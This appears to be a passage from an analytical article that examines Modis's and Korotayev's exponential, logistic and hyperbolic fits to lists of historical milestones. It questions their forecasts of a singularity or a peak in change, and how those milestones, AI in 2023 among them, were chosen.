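| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

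Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that the rate of such "paradigm shifts" was doubling every decade. On this list, the rate rose 1.6-fold between the interval that began in 1949 and the one that began in 1995, whereas doubling every decade would have raised it about 24-fold. He could answer that he would choose different events, such as the World Wide Web, and count them more finely.

### When the next milestone was due

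In his 2012 chapter, Modis fitted two curves to the 28 milestones. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. They gave very different dates for the milestones after the Internet:

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

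If milestones follow the exponential, each interval between them is about 47% as long as the one before. The intervals after 2009 would be 6.5 years, 3.1 years, 1.5 years and so on, adding up to only about 12 years even if the series never ended. Modis calculated that milestones would arrive every six days by 2022 and that change would become infinite less than a year later. He took this as a reason to reject the exponential, and noted in 2012 that there was still no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009.

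Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone after 1995. The exponential curve had predicted an interval of about 13 years and the logistic 38. The actual interval was 28 years, ten years shorter than the logistic prediction but proportionally closer to it than to the exponential one. Modis's 2006 review had also given a range of 13.4 to 38 years after 1995, which includes 2023, though a range of almost 25 years is easy to hit.

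AI's early arrival weakens Modis's claim that change has peaked. The two intervals before it were each 46 years long, which looked like the start of a slowdown, but the next was 28 years. Modis writes in the 2026 paper that the shortening of intervals has recently slowed, but it paused once and then resumed. All the declines in his curve are still in the future.

His view of AI has changed along with the fit. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity, his later term for change, than the Internet had, and placed it at the start of the decline. In 2025 he expected it to add slightly more than the Internet. The 2026 paper places AI at the end of the maximum and says more cautiously that complexity has "possibly crested." His estimate of the peak has thus moved from the mid-1990s, in the 2012 chapter, to roughly the present.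 Fitted S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low, so one would expect this shift if the true peak were still some way off, or if there were none.

All three papers put the next milestone around 2050. The 2025 paper gives 2050 or 2052, depending on whether the fit uses all the events or only the major ones, and puts the following milestone between 2085 and 2092. Modis suggests that advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing might together make up the next milestone. If something comparable to the Internet arrived by 2040 instead, AI's value would be about 0.059, far above his peak of roughly 0.036, and the curve would still be rising.

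### The same milestones as a hyperbola

Other researchers have taken the list to predict a singularity even sooner than Kurzweil does. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the intervals into a number of milestones per year, y, and found that it closely follows a hyperbola:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year, so the rate becomes infinite in 2029. Modis's exponential fit has the same pattern when plotted against time instead of milestone number. If each interval is a fraction r of the one before, the current interval is (1 − r) times the time left before the final date. The rate is then 1/(1 − r) divided by the time left. A constant of 2.054 corresponds to an r of about 0.51, so each interval is about half as long as the last.

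The physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list of 20 turning points without using any of Modis's sources. Korotayev found almost the same curve for it, with a constant of 1.886 and a final date of 2027. He had distrusted both lists because of how their authors chose and dated events, but he began to take them seriously after seeing this agreement.

The agreement suggests that the pattern isn't just Modis's taste. But both men made their lists around 2000, and both may have remembered recent events in more detail. If people name events at intervals proportional to how long ago they happened, the rate of events follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite close to the year they make the list. The fits have an R-squared of 0.999, but the rates span eight powers of ten, so a milestone that comes ten years late hardly changes the R-squared.

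Korotayev himself doesn't expect infinite change in 2029. He compares the curve to a formula published in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, in which world population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. With the constants Korotayev uses, the formula fits the population well up to about 1970 but gives 31 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Korotayev therefore reads such a date as a sign that a trend is about to bend, and he thinks the pace of change has already begun to slow.

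The milestones since 2000 fit that reading better than they fit the hyperbola. Korotayev's formula puts the next milestone after the Internet (1995) within 17 years, around 2012. If AI in 2023 was the next one, it came about 11 years late. Panov had calculated that the singularity would come in 2004, and later studied the slowdown of science and technology.

### Who decides what counts

All these forecasts assume that the right events were chosen. For the 2025 paper, Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates and ended up with 128 events. Most came from four lists: the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, one by Modis and a colleague, and one by ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Four other scientists reviewed the list and each suggested one or two additions. Modis calls an event "major" if it appears at least twice, but the lists aren't independent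 if ChatGPT was trained on the same histories the other authors used.

Revisions have changed the early milestones. In the 2012 version, Homo sapiens appeared 555,000 years ago, well before people tamed fire. The current version puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and Homo sapiens later, at 300,000 years ago. It also combines the farming and city milestones. Modis points out that the early events barely affect the fit, because the data depart from a pure exponential only from the Renaissance onward. But that leaves five measured intervals as evidence that growth is slowing, and the curve has three adjustable constants.

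In 2012 Modis raised the possibility that milestones seem to crowd together only because people forget older events, and he doubted that anyone in a thousand years would remember Facebook. In 2025 he answered that the most important events survive in memory, and that few can have been forgotten since the Renaissance. That is a reasonable defense of the older milestones, but not of the newest ones, whose importance nobody can yet compare with that of the printing press.

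A single decision about how to count recent events can reverse the result. The 2026 paper groups AI with big data and social media and dates them all to 2023. If Modis had instead counted social media and the smartphone as a separate milestone in 2009, the interval after the Internet would have been 14 years, and the exponential fit's first forecast would have been exactly right. Someone else could add deep learning, the method behind modern AI, as the milestone due in 2015.

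The assumption of equal importance has a similar effect. Modis defends it by saying that the milestones were all transformative enough to be broadly comparable. But the values around his peak differ by less than a factor of two. If AI were twice as important as the Internet, its value would double and the peak would disappear. His definition also makes a milestone's importance depend on the time until the next one, which nobody knows when they add the milestone to the list. To make 2050 a real test, historians would have to agree now on what will count as a milestone, before either side knows which definition would support its forecast.
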